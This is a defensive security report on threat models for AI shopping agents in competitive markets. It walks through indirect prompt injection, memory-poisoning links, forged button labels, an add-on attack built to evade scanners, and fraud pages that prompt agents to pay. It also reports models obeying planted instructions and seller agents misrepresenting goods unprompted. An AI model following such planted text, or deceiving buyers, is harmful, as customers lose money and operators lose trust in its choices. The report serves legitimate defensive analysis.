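# Adversarial threat models for AI systems deployed in competitive markets

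## What a threat model is, and what competition adds to it

A threat model is a written account of what a system must protect, who might attack it, what those attackers want, know and can access, and which attacks the system must withstand. Security engineers write one before choosing defences because they can't judge a defence without knowing which attacker it has to stop. The practice predates modern AI and now covers AI systems that recommend products, buy, sell, negotiate or set prices. These systems work in contested markets, where several parties gain or lose money depending on what the system decides and can act to change the decision.

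This report's running example is a hypothetical shopping agent that makes 10,000 purchases a month. For each purchase, it fetches ten competing listings written by the sellers and buys from one of them. The operator is the company that deploys the agent and decides its instructions and sources of revenue. Each customer is a principal, the person or firm the agent acts for. The sellers are neither operators nor principals, but they write most of what the agent reads before it spends a customer's money.

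### The parts of a threat model

*What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (Rescorla, 2026) describes a threat model in terms of the attackers, their capabilities and their objective. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, sorts attacks on AI systems by the type of system, the stage of its life cycle when the attack occurs, and the attacker's goals, capabilities, access and knowledge. For a commercial system, it helps to write down the asset, the adversary, the adversary's goal, access, knowledge and budget, and the failure that counts as a loss.

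The threat model in *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (Qian and Kang, 2026) covers agents that shop by looking at screenshots and have orders to buy the cheapest item. The asset is the customer's money. The adversary is a merchant trying to sell a high-margin product that does not meet the customer's criteria. The merchant can upload pictures of its own product but cannot alter the platform's interface or a competitor's pictures. It can fully inspect openly available models, but not the model it attacks. Its budget limits how far it can alter each pixel, typically to 8/255 of the full range, so that the picture looks unchanged to a person. The loss occurs when the agent clicks the expensive item.

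Qian and Kang also explicitly assume that the merchant knows where on the screen its product will appear. They state that this makes their attacker stronger than a merchant who only uploads a picture, and that their results therefore come from a controlled benchmark and do not carry over to every live shop.

Stating the loss also determines how to measure an attack. The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which an attack achieves its stated goal, and it should be reported with a baseline, the rate at which the same outcome occurs without an attack. In Qian and Kang's tests, agents running on models that are now old chose the expensive item in 2 to 4 percent of scenarios without an attack. The baseline is much higher for the shopping agent. An agent that chose evenly among ten equally good listings would buy each one 10 percent of the time, so a seller who reports a success rate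 of 15 percent has raised that rate by five percentage points.

Here is a first threat model for that agent, with a single seller as the adversary:

| Part | The shopping agent |
|---|---|
| Asset | Customers' money, and purchases that follow their requests |
| Adversary | A seller with a listing on some of the shelves |
| Goal | More sales of its own product |
| Access | The text and pictures of its own listing, but no access to the agent's instructions or to rivals' listings |
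| Knowledge | Whatever is public about the agent, plus the seller's own sales figures |
| Budget | The hours it takes to rewrite a listing, and the risk of losing the seller's account |
| Loss | The agent buys this product where, on the facts, another suited the customer better |

NIST calls the loss in the last row an integrity violation, meaning deliberate interference that makes a system fail its intended objectives and produce output that serves the adversary. NIST also covers attacks that steal information or disable a service. A shopping agent can suffer those too, but a seller who wants sales has little use for them.

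### How an agent works, and where outsiders' text comes in

An agent is a language model that acts through tools, for example by searching, sending messages or making payments. The term has no settled definition. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, uses a similar working description: a system that uses external tools to carry out goal-directed tasks for a user.

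The model only produces text. A surrounding program, which Rescorla calls the agent wrapper, does everything else. Suppose a customer asks for a kettle under $40. The wrapper sends the request to the model, along with descriptions of the available tools. The model replies with structured text that names a tool, here a product search. The wrapper recognises the format, runs the search and feeds the ten listings back to the model without telling the customer. The model may then call for reviews or delivery times, and finally for the payment tool. This repeats until the model produces an ordinary reply, which the wrapper passes to the customer.

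Many agents also keep a memory, so something the model read in March can affect a purchase in May. A seller who gets a promotional line stored in that memory (memory poisoning) continues to influence the agent after the original page is gone.

A trust boundary is a point where text or data written by a party with other interests enters the system. In the kettle purchase, the important one is where the search returns the listings. Only the operator and the customer have a right to direct the agent, but the ten sellers' text reaches it in the same place and form as theirs.

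Older software had a version of this problem and largely solved it. In an attack known as SQL injection, an attacker could type database commands into a web form and have the database run them. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, which pass the form's contents separately so that the database engine never treats them as commands. Language models have no equivalent. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C explains that a model has no separate categories for data and instructions; it predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from all the text so far. *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (2026) attributes this to the architecture, in which every input token, whatever its source, passes through the same attention mechanism, the part of the model that works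 out which pieces of text bear on which others.

Developers label the text a model receives by its source. They wrap the customer's words in one kind of tag and search results in another, and they train models to give the two different authority. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes such labels and warnings as useful engineering practice but not a hard security boundary.

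*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) offers a possible explanation of why the labels fail. The researchers wrapped identical copies of neutral text in different tags and trained simple classifiers to tell from a model's internal state which tag was in force. Only the tags differed, so the classifiers could learn nothing else. The researchers then ran the classifiers on text whose style and tag disagreed, and the classifications matched the style. A passage that sounded like a user's request registered inside the model as a user's request, even when it was tagged as outside material. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2 percent where this confusion was lowest to 70 percent where it was highest. That result alone is a correlation, but in a separate experiment the researchers reworded the injected text to remove the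 imitated style while keeping its argument, and the success rate fell from 61 percent to 10 percent.

Indirect prompt injection exploits this by placing instructions in content that a model reads while working, so that the model follows them as if its user had given them. David C's example is a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's system to approve it. The applicant can do this without access to that system, and a seller can do the same to the shopping agent. David C thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully fix this vulnerability, and he advises treating the model as "inherently confusable".

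Claims of protection therefore need to state which attacks they cover. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) classifies prompt injections along nine dimensions, including whether an average person would recognise the text as an injection, whether the attacker has split it across several places, and whether it disrupts or preserves the user's original task. An operator might, for instance, test its shopping agent against listings that order it to email the customer's address book to a stranger, and find that the agent resists them. That test doesn't cover the injection a kettle seller would more likely write, which stays on the subject of kettles and still lets the customer get one.

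Even a perfect separation of instructions from data would leave the shopping agent exposed. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) notes that hostile data can corrupt what an agent does even when the agent follows no outside instruction. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) explains that the agent has to use the data in its reasoning, so the data can bias it. For example, a listing that claims 1.7 litres for a 1.2-litre kettle contains no command, but it can still mislead the agent. An email assistant could in principle refuse to act on anything a stranger writes, but a shopping agent has to weigh what sellers write to do its job.

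### What a contested market changes

Research on agent security is usually about intruders. In *Agent Hacks Agents* (2026), for example, the attacker tries to make an agent expose protected data or alter resources without permission. Most parties with a reason to influence a shopping agent, however, are lawful businesses that want it to make a purchase, which it has permission to do.

This weakens a standard protection, which is to assume that the model will go wrong and restrict what it can do. Rescorla discusses a 2025 case in which a researcher found hidden prompts in 18 papers on a preprint site. Some of the prompts told any AI reviewer to give only a positive review, though it is unclear whether they worked. Rescorla observes that restricting a compromised model can stop it from sending out private email, for example, but not from writing a biased review. Buying the wrong kettle is the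 same kind of failure, because every step was allowed.

The gains are also small. Suppose one seller's kettle appears on 400 of the 10,000 shelves in a month, always among equals, and so sells about 40 units. A reworded title raises its chance on each shelf from 10 to 15 percent, and it sells about 60. At an assumed profit of $5 a unit, the seller gains $100. No customer has lost enough to complain, and no single purchase looks wrong to a reviewer. Yet the new title keeps working the next month at no further cost, and the seller can use the same wording for its other products.

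Sellers can also see their results and try again. *Agent Hacks Agents* models the attacker as a content publisher who may edit only one surface and uses the agent's responses to shape the next attempt. A seller gets similar feedback from its own sales figures. If sales average 40 a month and each shelf gives the seller an independent one-in-ten chance of a sale, the monthly total typically varies by about 6 either way through chance, so a jump to 60 stands out within a month. Real demand varies more than that, so the signal would take longer to detect. David C expects that attackers will usually have to refine their attacks, and he suggests watching for failed tool calls as an early sign. A seller's failed attempts would not produce that sign, because they are just listings that sold no better than before.

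Once one seller's title works, the other nine sellers on the shelf lose sales until they copy it. Businesses that would never have thought of attacking anything end up using the same trick to avoid losing sales. An operator who plans only for bad actors will miss most of this behavior.

### Where marketing ends and manipulation begins

Sellers have always written to persuade, so an agent that ignored persuasive text would have to ignore most listings. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), an audit of sellers' influence on AI shoppers, cites earlier experiments with a test bed called ABxLab. In those experiments, researchers changed the prices, ratings, product order and wording that several agents saw, and the agents' choices shifted by large and predictable amounts. A lower price is a good reason to buy something, but a higher place in the list is not, at least when the order carries no information.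 A change in wording can give an agent either a good reason or a bad one.

An operator can test whether a phrase about a product informs an agent's choice or sways it regardless of the facts by making two comparisons. First, the operator removes the phrase and leaves the product unchanged, which shows whether the phrase has any effect. Second, the operator keeps the phrase but changes the fact behind it so that the phrase is no longer true. If the agent could have checked the fact and still buys just as often, the phrase was swaying the choice by itself. If the agent's choice changes with the fact, the phrase was informing it.

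Most cases are then easy to classify. "Two-year guarantee" should raise sales if the guarantee exists. A line telling AI assistants to rank this listing first fails because it contains no information about the kettle. An invented capacity looks like information, but it would influence the agent the same way whatever the kettle's real capacity, so it fails too.

"Best-seller" is a harder case. It may be true of one product out of ten, but if the agent gives the phrase the same weight on all ten, it has the same effect whether it is true or false. A seller who uses it truthfully has done nothing wrong. The fault is in how the agent weighs the phrase, so the operator should correct the agent rather than punish that seller. The phrase still belongs in the threat model, because the customer ends up with the same kettle whether or not the seller was honest.

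The comparisons are also hard to interpret, because changing one detail of a listing can change what the model assumes about others. *A Cue's Hidden Price* cites simulations in which researchers changed only a product's price, and the model also changed its assumptions about details missing from the prompt, such as the prices of competing products. "Professional grade" might similarly lead an agent to assume a sturdier heating element that nobody mentioned. Stating the relevant facts on every test listing would leave the agent less to guess. Real listings omit many facts, however, and some borderline cases will remain hard to judge.

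### Harm in two directions

The threats discussed so far come from outsiders who manipulate the system, but the system itself may also manipulate outsiders. *BazaarBench* (2026), a simulated marketplace of language-model agents, counts it as a failure when a seller's agent overstates an item's condition or lists goods the seller does not own. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) uses a market to test whether agents exploit weak reputation systems without being prompted, and *Toolflation* (2026) concerns seller agents that distort a market for software tools, also without prompting.

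The operator has to fill in the seven parts again for this direction. The asset is now other people's money and their ability to rely on what the agent tells them. The adversary may be the agent itself or the operator who profits from its behaviour, and its access is every conversation the agent holds. The line between informing and manipulating is the same, but the operator's incentive to look for manipulation changes most. An operator has a reason to find out when sellers mislead its shopping agent, because its own customers lose, but it has less reason to check whether its selling agent exaggerates, because its revenue goes up and the loss falls on strangers. A shopping agent can also steer the customers it buys for if its operator earns a commission from some of the ten sellers.

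A single listing can involve both directions. If a selling agent writes the false capacity in the listing for the 1.2-litre kettle, the shopping agent's operator has to treat the selling agent as an adversary, and the firm that deployed the selling agent has to treat the false claim as a failure of its own system.

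## Mapping the system and the parties who can reach it

Rivals, reviewers, advertisers and the marketplace can all change what a shopping agent reads, each by a different route, so a threat model with one seller as the adversary leaves out most of the parties who can reach the agent. To find those routes, an operator can draw how data flows through the system, mark every trust boundary, list who can write to each input, and then record each party's goal, access, knowledge and budget.

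### The four steps

Microsoft advises teams to start with what they want to protect, then study the system as it actually runs rather than as the design documents simplify it. For the shopping agent, the diagram follows the customer's request to the wrapper, the model, the search tool and the marketplace, then follows the listings back to the model and ends at the payment tool. It should also show where the wrapper combines text from several sources into the prompt, which is everything the model receives at one step. Microsoft treats the place where the text is combined as a security boundary in its own right, because assumptions about which text to trust build up there unnoticed.

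The operator then marks the trust boundaries on the drawing, including those at the search results and the agent's memory. Microsoft's *Complete AI threat modeling* recommends recording each tool's permissions alongside these boundaries. In this system, the search tool can only read, but the payment tool can spend money, and data that crosses any of the boundaries can reach the payment tool.

The third step takes the most work because a single web page has many authors. The seller provides the title, description and pictures, buyers write the reviews, and advertisers pay for the sponsored places. The marketplace orders the results and awards the badges. Some parties also affect the page indirectly. For example, the marketplace calculates the star rating, but anyone who can post a review can change it. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025), a set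 of tests for planted text, uses copies of Amazon, Gmail, Google Calendar, LinkedIn, DoorDash and Upwork. These sites were chosen because users can edit so much of what appears there, including reviews, comments, posts and profiles.

Some of what the model reads comes from the agent's own wrapper, and outsiders can sometimes forge it. When a web agent summarises reviews on a shopping site, it typically receives the page as text in which the wrapper has given each button and link an identifier. The model clicks an item by naming its identifier. Wrappers usually assign identifiers in the order the items appear, so an outsider who can write on the page can predict one and plant text that imitates the wrapper's labels. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) shows that attackers can use this weakness to make agents click where they choose, and confirms it in three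 real products: Claude in Chrome, Antigravity and Nanobrowser. A map should therefore show page text and wrapper labels as separate inputs, and note that anyone who can write the page text can forge the labels.

The last step is to describe the parties. For the shopping agent, the result might look like this:

| Party | Goal | Access | Knowledge | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seller | More sales of its own product | Text, pictures and price in its own listing | Its own sales figures and public facts about the agent | Hours of rewriting, and an account it could lose |
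| Rival seller | Fewer sales for a competitor | Reviews of the competitor's product and complaints about it | The competitor's public listing, position and reviews | The price of fake reviews, and the risk of a lawsuit |
| Reviewer | To share an experience, or to earn a fee from a seller | Review text and a star rating | Whatever the product page displays | The price of one purchase, which a seller may refund |
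| Marketplace | Fees, advertising income and sales of its own brands | Order of results, badges, ratings and page layout | Every search and purchase on its site | Large, but sellers or regulators may object |
| Advertiser | More sales for each dollar of advertising | Sponsored places and the wording in them | Reports on clicks and sales | An advertising budget it renews each month |
| Fraudster | Payment for goods it never sends, or card details | New seller accounts, fake shops and any public text | Its own trials, and tricks other fraudsters share | Little per attempt, and no account worth keeping |
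| Operator | Revenue, possibly including commissions | Instructions, tools, memory and choice of model | Full records of what the agent read and did | Large, but customers may leave |
| Customer | A suitable product, and occasionally a refund they are not owed | Requests, saved preferences and returns | How the agent handled their earlier requests | Their own time and their account |

The rows describe roles, and one company can fill several. A marketplace that sells its own brand of kettle is also a seller, and it controls where its kettle appears. A seller that pays for reviews adds a reviewer's access to its own. Before assessing what any party can do, the operator should combine the access of parties that could plausibly work together.

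The budget column also shows which penalties would deter attackers. The threat of losing an account may restrain an established seller, but a fraudster would open another. Whether an attack would repay its cost is a separate calculation.

The operator and the customer belong in the table even though both have a right to direct the agent, because either can use it against someone else. People can also cause harm unintentionally. Microsoft asks teams to plan for users who overestimate a system or stop checking its answers. A customer who believes the agent has compared every kettle on the market, when it has read only ten listings, is unlikely to notice a poor choice.

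### How a map can miss an input

Rein Security, a security vendor, claims to have found a gap of this kind in a major retailer's AI shopping assistant. According to SecurityInfoWatch's *Retailer's AI Shopping Assistant Found Vulnerable to Five-Stage Exploit Chain*, shoppers could type into either a chat box or a search field. A filter appeared to keep conversations to shopping topics. Rein says the filter was weaker on the search field than on the chat box, so instructions typed there could bypass it.

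Rein describes the search field as the main way in for a five-stage attack. The attack began with the assistant's product comparison feature, which could fetch pages from outside websites, including pages an attacker controlled. Rein says its researchers then extracted parts of the assistant's internal prompt and information about its tools, before running their own code in the system behind it. They also report finding Google Maps access keys in the app's traffic. They say they needed only the public app.

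Rein is describing its own work here, and security vendors benefit from alarming findings. It withheld the retailer's name for legal reasons, which makes the account hard for outsiders to check. Rein says it reported the flaws to the retailer on 13 March 2026, and that they were still unfixed when Rein published its account on 16 July.

The mapping error is easy to make, even if some stages of Rein's attack were less serious than Rein claims. A diagram with a single arrow for "what the customer types" would look complete, and a reviewer who saw a filter on that arrow would check no further. Microsoft warns that AI systems tend to fail more in the gaps between components than at their most obvious boundaries.

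The shopping agent's operator can reduce this risk by listing every text field, page and file separately on the map, along with the checks that apply to each. It can then test the map by putting a different nonsense word into each input and searching the model's prompts for those words. If a word turns up in a prompt that the map doesn't connect to that input, the map is missing a route.

### What the common frameworks add

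Once the map exists, the operator has to ask what each party could do at each boundary. Published frameworks help by listing threats others have already thought of.

Microsoft's STRIDE checklist covers six types of threat: spoofing (posing as someone else), tampering, repudiation (denying an action afterwards), information disclosure, denial of service, and elevation of privilege (gaining permissions one should not have). Huang (2025), in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*, considers it a good starting point but notes that it doesn't address poisoned training data or the effects agents have on one another. STRIDE also misses some commercial threats. It covers a rival who posts reviews under invented names, since the rival is spoofing customers, but none of the six categories fits a seller who writes "best-seller" in its own listing, because the seller is using its own name and editing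 text it has permission to edit.

*ATLAS* (2026), from the US research organisation MITRE, is a much larger catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Version 2026.07 sorts techniques into 16 groups by the attacker's goal, such as gathering information, gaining access or stealing data. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, report that MITRE now updates the catalogue monthly and that a recent project added more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques. Each technique has a label for the evidence behind it. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines "feasible" as shown to work in a research or academic setting, and the catalogue uses "demonstrated" and "realized" for techniques with stronger evidence. An operator with limited time can use the labels to decide what to examine first.

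The ATLAS group closest to the seller's case is Impact. Its description mentions business processes that look fine but have been altered to serve an adversary's goals, and a month of slightly wrong kettle purchases would fit that. Many of the other groups describe an intruder who breaks in, avoids detection and moves through a network, but a seller doesn't need to break in because the agent comes to read the seller's listing. MITRE also has a separate Fight Fraud Framework for fraudsters' methods, so an operator who expects fraudsters should consult both frameworks.

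The OWASP list is shorter and specific to agents. OWASP (2025), an open community of security specialists, released the 2026 edition of its Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025, with input from more than 100 contributors. FINOS's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, a reference page for financial firms, lists entries including agent goal hijack, memory and context poisoning, and human-agent trust exploitation. OWASP says it designed the entries in response to real incidents, and its example for goal hijack is hidden prompts that made AI assistants leak data. An instruction planted in a listing would fit that entry well, but persuasive wording fits it poorly because the agent is still trying to buy the best kettle and misjudges which one that is.

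MAESTRO, from the industry body Cloud Security Alliance, divides an agent system into layers and lists threats for each. Huang's original version has seven layers, from the underlying model up to the "agent ecosystem", where agents interact with users and businesses. *MAESTRO v2*, released for open peer review on 22 June 2026, expands these to ten layers in three domains.

Huang's top layer deals with markets more directly than STRIDE does. It lists false ratings and reviews, manipulated pricing and inaccurate descriptions, but the products are AI agents. For example, "marketplace manipulation" means promoting a malicious agent or damaging a legitimate agent's reputation. Huang doesn't extend these entries to other products, such as kettles, but an operator can.

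STRIDE sorts threats by the kind of violation, ATLAS by the attacker's purpose, OWASP by type of risk and MAESTRO by layer. None of the four starts from who earns money when a lawful decision changes. An operator in a contested market can add two questions at each boundary: who gains if the agent chooses differently, and would they have to break any rule to make that happen? These questions bring in the seller's "best-seller" claim and the operator's own commissions, which are easy to overlook when the people drawing the map work for the operator.

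### Attacks sorted by the part of the agent they target

The map shows where an attack enters, but an operator also needs to know what the attack does once inside. *AI Agent Traps*, a Google DeepMind paper by Franklin, Tomašev and colleagues, classifies attacks by the part of the agent they target. A trap is content that someone has placed in a web page or other digital resource to misdirect or exploit an agent that reads it. The researchers expect criminals and states to set traps, as well as companies that want undisclosed endorsements of their products.

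| Class of trap | Target | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Content injection | Perception | Hides commands in page code, images or formatting, where people do not see them |
| Semantic manipulation | Reasoning | Slants the wording or framing so that the agent reaches the attacker's conclusion without an open command |
| Cognitive state | Memory and learning | Plants false facts or misleading examples that the agent later relies on |
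| Behavioural control | Action | Gives commands that make the agent leak data or start other agents that serve the attacker |
| Systemic | Many agents at once | Sends a signal that sets off a harmful collective reaction, such as a sudden sell-off |
| Human-in-the-loop | The person supervising | Uses the agent's output to mislead that person or wear down their attention |

Behavioural control has the clearest evidence from deployed systems. Franklin and colleagues cite a case study in which a single crafted email made Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, send an attacker the private material it could access. The click attacks on Claude in Chrome and the other two web agents also belong in this class. Both findings show that real products were vulnerable, which is weaker evidence than a record of criminals using the attack on customers.

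People have tried content injection in practice, for example by hiding prompts in research papers, but the measured effects come from experiments. In one experiment that Franklin and colleagues cite, instructions hidden in the code of 280 web pages changed 15 to 29 percent of the summaries, depending on the model.

The evidence cited for attacks on memory is also experimental. One attack succeeded more than 80 percent of the time while leaving the agent's other behaviour largely unaffected, so an operator checking ordinary purchases might see nothing wrong.

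The evidence for semantic manipulation is also mostly experimental. In one study, shopping agents on a budget chose less nutritious groceries after reading distressing stories. Franklin and colleagues also suggest that in July 2025 the chatbot Grok arguably adopted a description of itself that was circulating online, which could have happened without anyone planning it.

The other two classes are more speculative. The best-known precedent for systemic traps is the Flash Crash of 2010, when automated trading programs reacted to one another and amplified a large sell order. Those programs were not language-model agents, and the paper cites the crash as an example of a chain reaction rather than of a trap. For traps aimed at supervisors, the paper cites an incident report showing that hidden text could make summarising tools repeat ransomware commands as if they were repair instructions.

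Franklin has described the evidence more confidently in public than the paper does. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind study exposes six traps* quotes him as writing that the attacks "aren't theoretical" and that every type has a documented proof of concept. The paper describes systemic and human-in-the-loop traps as a more theoretical danger, likely to emerge as more agents do business with one another. A proof of concept shows that an attack can work under some conditions, but not how often an operator should expect it.

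The clearest evidence from deployed products concerns leaked data and hijacked clicks, but a kettle seller is more likely to try slanted wording. Franklin and colleagues warn that traps can be indistinguishable from harmless persuasion. An operator who looked only for attacks proven against deployed products would probably give too little attention to the listings.

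## Instructions planted in pages, links and memory

A seller, a rival or a fraudster can plant an instruction in anything a shopping agent reads. The instruction changes a purchase only if the wrapper passes it to the model and the model follows it.

### From a web page into the model

People who visit a page rarely see the instructions planted in it. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) confirmed 15,387 planted instructions on the public web. About 70 percent were in places that browsers never display, such as comments in a page's code or the headers a server sends with each page. Many of the others were displayed but hard to see, for example because the text was the same colour as the background.

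Whether an instruction reaches the model intact depends on how the wrapper converts the page. Khodayari and colleagues asked 13 models to summarise the pages containing 100 of the instructions, giving each model every page in four formats. The models followed the planted instruction in 3.9 percent of runs on plain text, 1.1 percent on the page's HTML code, 1.1 percent on a structured snapshot of the page as a browser displays it, and 0.2 percent on the server's full response. The researchers attribute the higher rate on plain text to the loss of formatting that would show the instruction was hidden, which makes it read like any other sentence.

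Part of the difference arose because HTML and full responses were too long for some models, so 20 to 26 percent of those runs ended in an error. The snapshot is a fairer comparison with plain text because it caused errors in only 3.5 percent of runs. An operator whose wrapper strips pages to plain text is therefore probably making planted instructions more effective.

Across all 5,200 runs, the models followed the planted instruction 81 times, or 1.6 percent. Small models reading plain text followed it most often, in 8 percent of runs, while the closed commercial models followed it in 5 of 800 runs. In six runs, a model pointed out the instruction and followed it anyway, so a warning in an agent's output doesn't prove that the agent ignored the instruction.

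### When the instruction backfires

In *The Injection Paradox*, Paeng (2026) gave models 40 documents about wireless earbuds and asked them to rank the products. Four of the documents covered a product from Edifier, a lesser-known brand, and one of those four contained a planted instruction to promote it. GPT-4o-mini, an older model, ranked the product in its top two in 17 percent of trials without the instruction and 40 percent with it. The instruction had the opposite effect on the Claude models, lowering the figure from 54 percent to 8 percent for Opus 4.6 and from 26 percent to 8 percent for Sonnet 4.6.

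The Claude models ranked other brands higher without refusing the task or giving a warning, and the penalty extended to documents that Paeng had not altered. When Paeng replaced the altered document with one about another brand, Opus still recommended the Edifier product in 28 percent of trials, based on the other three documents. When the altered document stayed in, with the instruction plus extra length and exaggerated praise, Opus recommended the product in none of 50 trials.

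A rival seller could easily exploit this reaction. It can't edit a competitor's listing, but it can review the competitor's kettle and include a clumsy instruction to recommend it. If the agent becomes less likely to recommend the kettle, as Opus did, the competitor loses sales without knowing why. Paeng raises this reverse attack only as a possibility. The experiment altered a whole article rather than a review, and newer models may react differently. An operator should test whether planted instructions make its own agent more or less likely to recommend a product, and should find out who wrote an instruction before penalising the seller it favours.

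### Links that write to an assistant's memory

In February 2026, Microsoft's security researchers described a practice they call AI Recommendation Poisoning, in which companies try to plant instructions in AI assistants' memories to promote themselves. It usually starts with a "Summarize with AI" button on a company's website, or a similar link in an email. The link's web address contains a prompt, so one click opens an assistant such as Copilot, ChatGPT or Claude with that prompt already entered. The prompt contains a request for the summary the reader wanted and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. If the assistant complies, it stores that instruction as though the reader had expressed a preference, and this can influence later conversations on the same subject.

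The researchers reviewed AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days. They found 50 distinct prompts of this kind from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including finance, health and legal services. All 31 were real businesses rather than hackers or scammers, and one was a security vendor. Most of the published examples are instructions for the assistant to treat a site as an authority or a source to cite. The most aggressive prompts were written to store complete marketing copy, including product features.

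Ready-made tools help explain why the practice spread. The researchers traced it to a free code package called CiteMET and to similar website plug-ins. Promoters describe these tools as a growth hack for search engine optimization (SEO), the long-established business of raising a site's position in search results. A marketing department can install one without knowing anything about security, and may not think of it as an attack.

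Microsoft counted attempts and did not measure how many recommendations changed. Its researchers say that the prompts' effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and that in multiple cases they could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier. Their story of a finance chief who commits millions on a poisoned assistant's advice is hypothetical. They don't give the total number of links they reviewed, so readers can't calculate a rate from the 50 prompts. The post includes search queries that security teams can use to look for such links in their own traffic.

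The observational study *From Prompt to Purchase* (2026) gives some idea of what a changed recommendation would be worth. Among people with no recent sign of interest in a brand, the share who visited the brand's own site rose by 2.4 percentage points after an assistant recommended the brand, and the share with retail activity involving the brand rose by 1.0 point. After a neutral mention, the increases were only 1.1 and 0.3 points. The study can't fully rule out that some of these people became interested in the brand during the same conversation.

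The links also get around a sensible defence in *Hidden in Memory* (2026), a paper on false memories planted through documents. Under its rule, an assistant may save a memory only if the user typed a request to save it. This blocks a line hidden in a document but not a "Summarize with AI" link, because the link fills the box where the user types and the wrapper then labels the text as the user's. If customers can open the shopping agent through a link, the operator's map needs a separate entry for text that arrives that way.

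### What a stored line can do later

*MEMORY Wins All* (Seo, Choi and colleagues, 2026) explains that many personal agents load their saved memory into the model's standing instructions at the start of each conversation. A saved line praising a kettle maker would therefore be present even when the customer asks for a toaster, without the agent having to look it up.

But a line in one customer's memory affects only that customer. The kettle seller from the first threat model appears on 400 of the 10,000 shelves each month and sells about 40 units. Suppose 1 percent of customers have its planted line in memory and the agent always follows it. The line then affects about 4 of those 400 shelves, where the seller makes 4 sales instead of an expected 0.4. At $5 profit a unit, it gains about $18 a month, compared with $100 from the reworded title. A free plug-in could still be worth the effort,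 particularly for a seller with hundreds of products.

The effect would be larger if the agent kept one memory for all its customers. Seo and colleagues describe an earlier attack, DrunkAgent, on a recommendation system that saves notes about each item. The attacker uploads a product description containing instructions that make the system store a promotional phrase in its notes, and the phrase keeps promoting the product in later recommendations. Sellers already have the access this requires because they write their own product descriptions.

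Filters can catch such descriptions because they contain an instruction to the system. Seo and colleagues designed an attack that avoids this by separating the instruction from the message. The attacker first publishes an add-on that summarises social media for a personal agent and includes a rule about which comments to save. The attacker then posts comments that read as ordinary opinions but have a statistical pattern in their wording. The add-on recognises the pattern and saves the comments. Because the instruction is in the add-on and the opinions are in the comments, each looks harmless when a filter checks it alone.

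In tests on an agent called OpenClaw, six smaller models gave answers matching the planted opinion at least 96 percent of the time, and GPT-5.5 did so 91 percent of the time in two of the four tasks. The add-on passed all eight scanners the researchers tried. However, the attack works only on people who install the add-on, and getting someone to do that is much harder than getting them to click a link. The researchers built a defence that caught 82.1 percent of the planted entries and wrongly flagged 5.6 percent of genuine ones. If one entry in a hundred were planted, only about 13 percent of the defence's alarms would be correct.

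An agent can also strengthen a planted claim when it saves it. *Manufactured Confidence* (2026) describes how memory systems rewrite tentative statements as confident facts, and notes that an attacker can trigger this with one harmless-looking sentence. A reviewer's guess that a kettle "might last longest" could become a stored fact about its durability. Other entries do harm by making the agent leave something out. In an example from *Remembered as Brief* (2026), an assistant saves a line from a document as the user's preference and therefore withholds a warning in later sessions. A shopping agent with such an entry might stop mentioning safety recalls, and the customer would have no false statement to notice.

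### Websites that ask agents to pay

Fraudsters plant instructions to get paid directly. Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, published in mid-2026, describes two campaigns the security company found on live websites.

The first used a site posing as documentation for a software library. The fraudsters used hidden text to present a payment as a routine step to clear an error message, and to direct the agent to buy a $3 licence key or send a similar sum in cryptocurrency. They repeated the demand in the page's structured data, a machine-readable block that search engines use for facts such as a product's price. Zscaler thinks some agents may give that block more weight than ordinary text.

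A later Zscaler summary shows the site among the top results for the library's name, but the library was fake, so few other sites would compete for that name. An agent would also have to come across the name before it could search for it, perhaps in the fraudsters' ten code repositories, which link to this and similar sites.

Amit Banker, Zscaler's director of security research, told SC Media that the low prices may be deliberate, because payments of $1 to $5 avoid fraud alerts and fall within most agents' spending limits. If the same trick added $3 to 1 percent of the shopping agent's purchases, customers would lose $300 a month in total, but each extra charge would look small next to the price of a $40 kettle.

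Zscaler tested the site on an agent that could browse and pay, in a sandbox with no real money and no spending limit. Of the 26 models it tried, 4 made the payment: two Llama models, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. That 15 percent rate applies to Zscaler's list, which included several old models, and isn't the chance that any particular agent would pay. Zscaler found no evidence that an agent had paid outside the test. The fraudsters' cryptocurrency wallet had received money, but in larger amounts than the payment demanded on the site, and human visitors saw the same demand.

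The second campaign imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. Hidden text claimed that the fake address was the official one and should rank first in searches. Zscaler asked the same 26 models which sites they would trust. None accepted the fake when they also had the genuine site. Without the genuine site, GPT-5.4 accepted the fake after reading it alongside other web pages, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it after reading it alone.

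The shopping agent's operator can use this result when the agent visits an unfamiliar shop. For a well-known brand, the operator can give the agent the maker's real address for comparison. A small seller may have no established site to compare with, so the agent would have to judge the page by its own claims.

### Forged data instead of commands

All these attacks depend on an instruction, even if the attacker moves it into an add-on. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, posted in July 2026, covers attacks that contain no command. The imitation button labels described earlier are one form of agent data injection.

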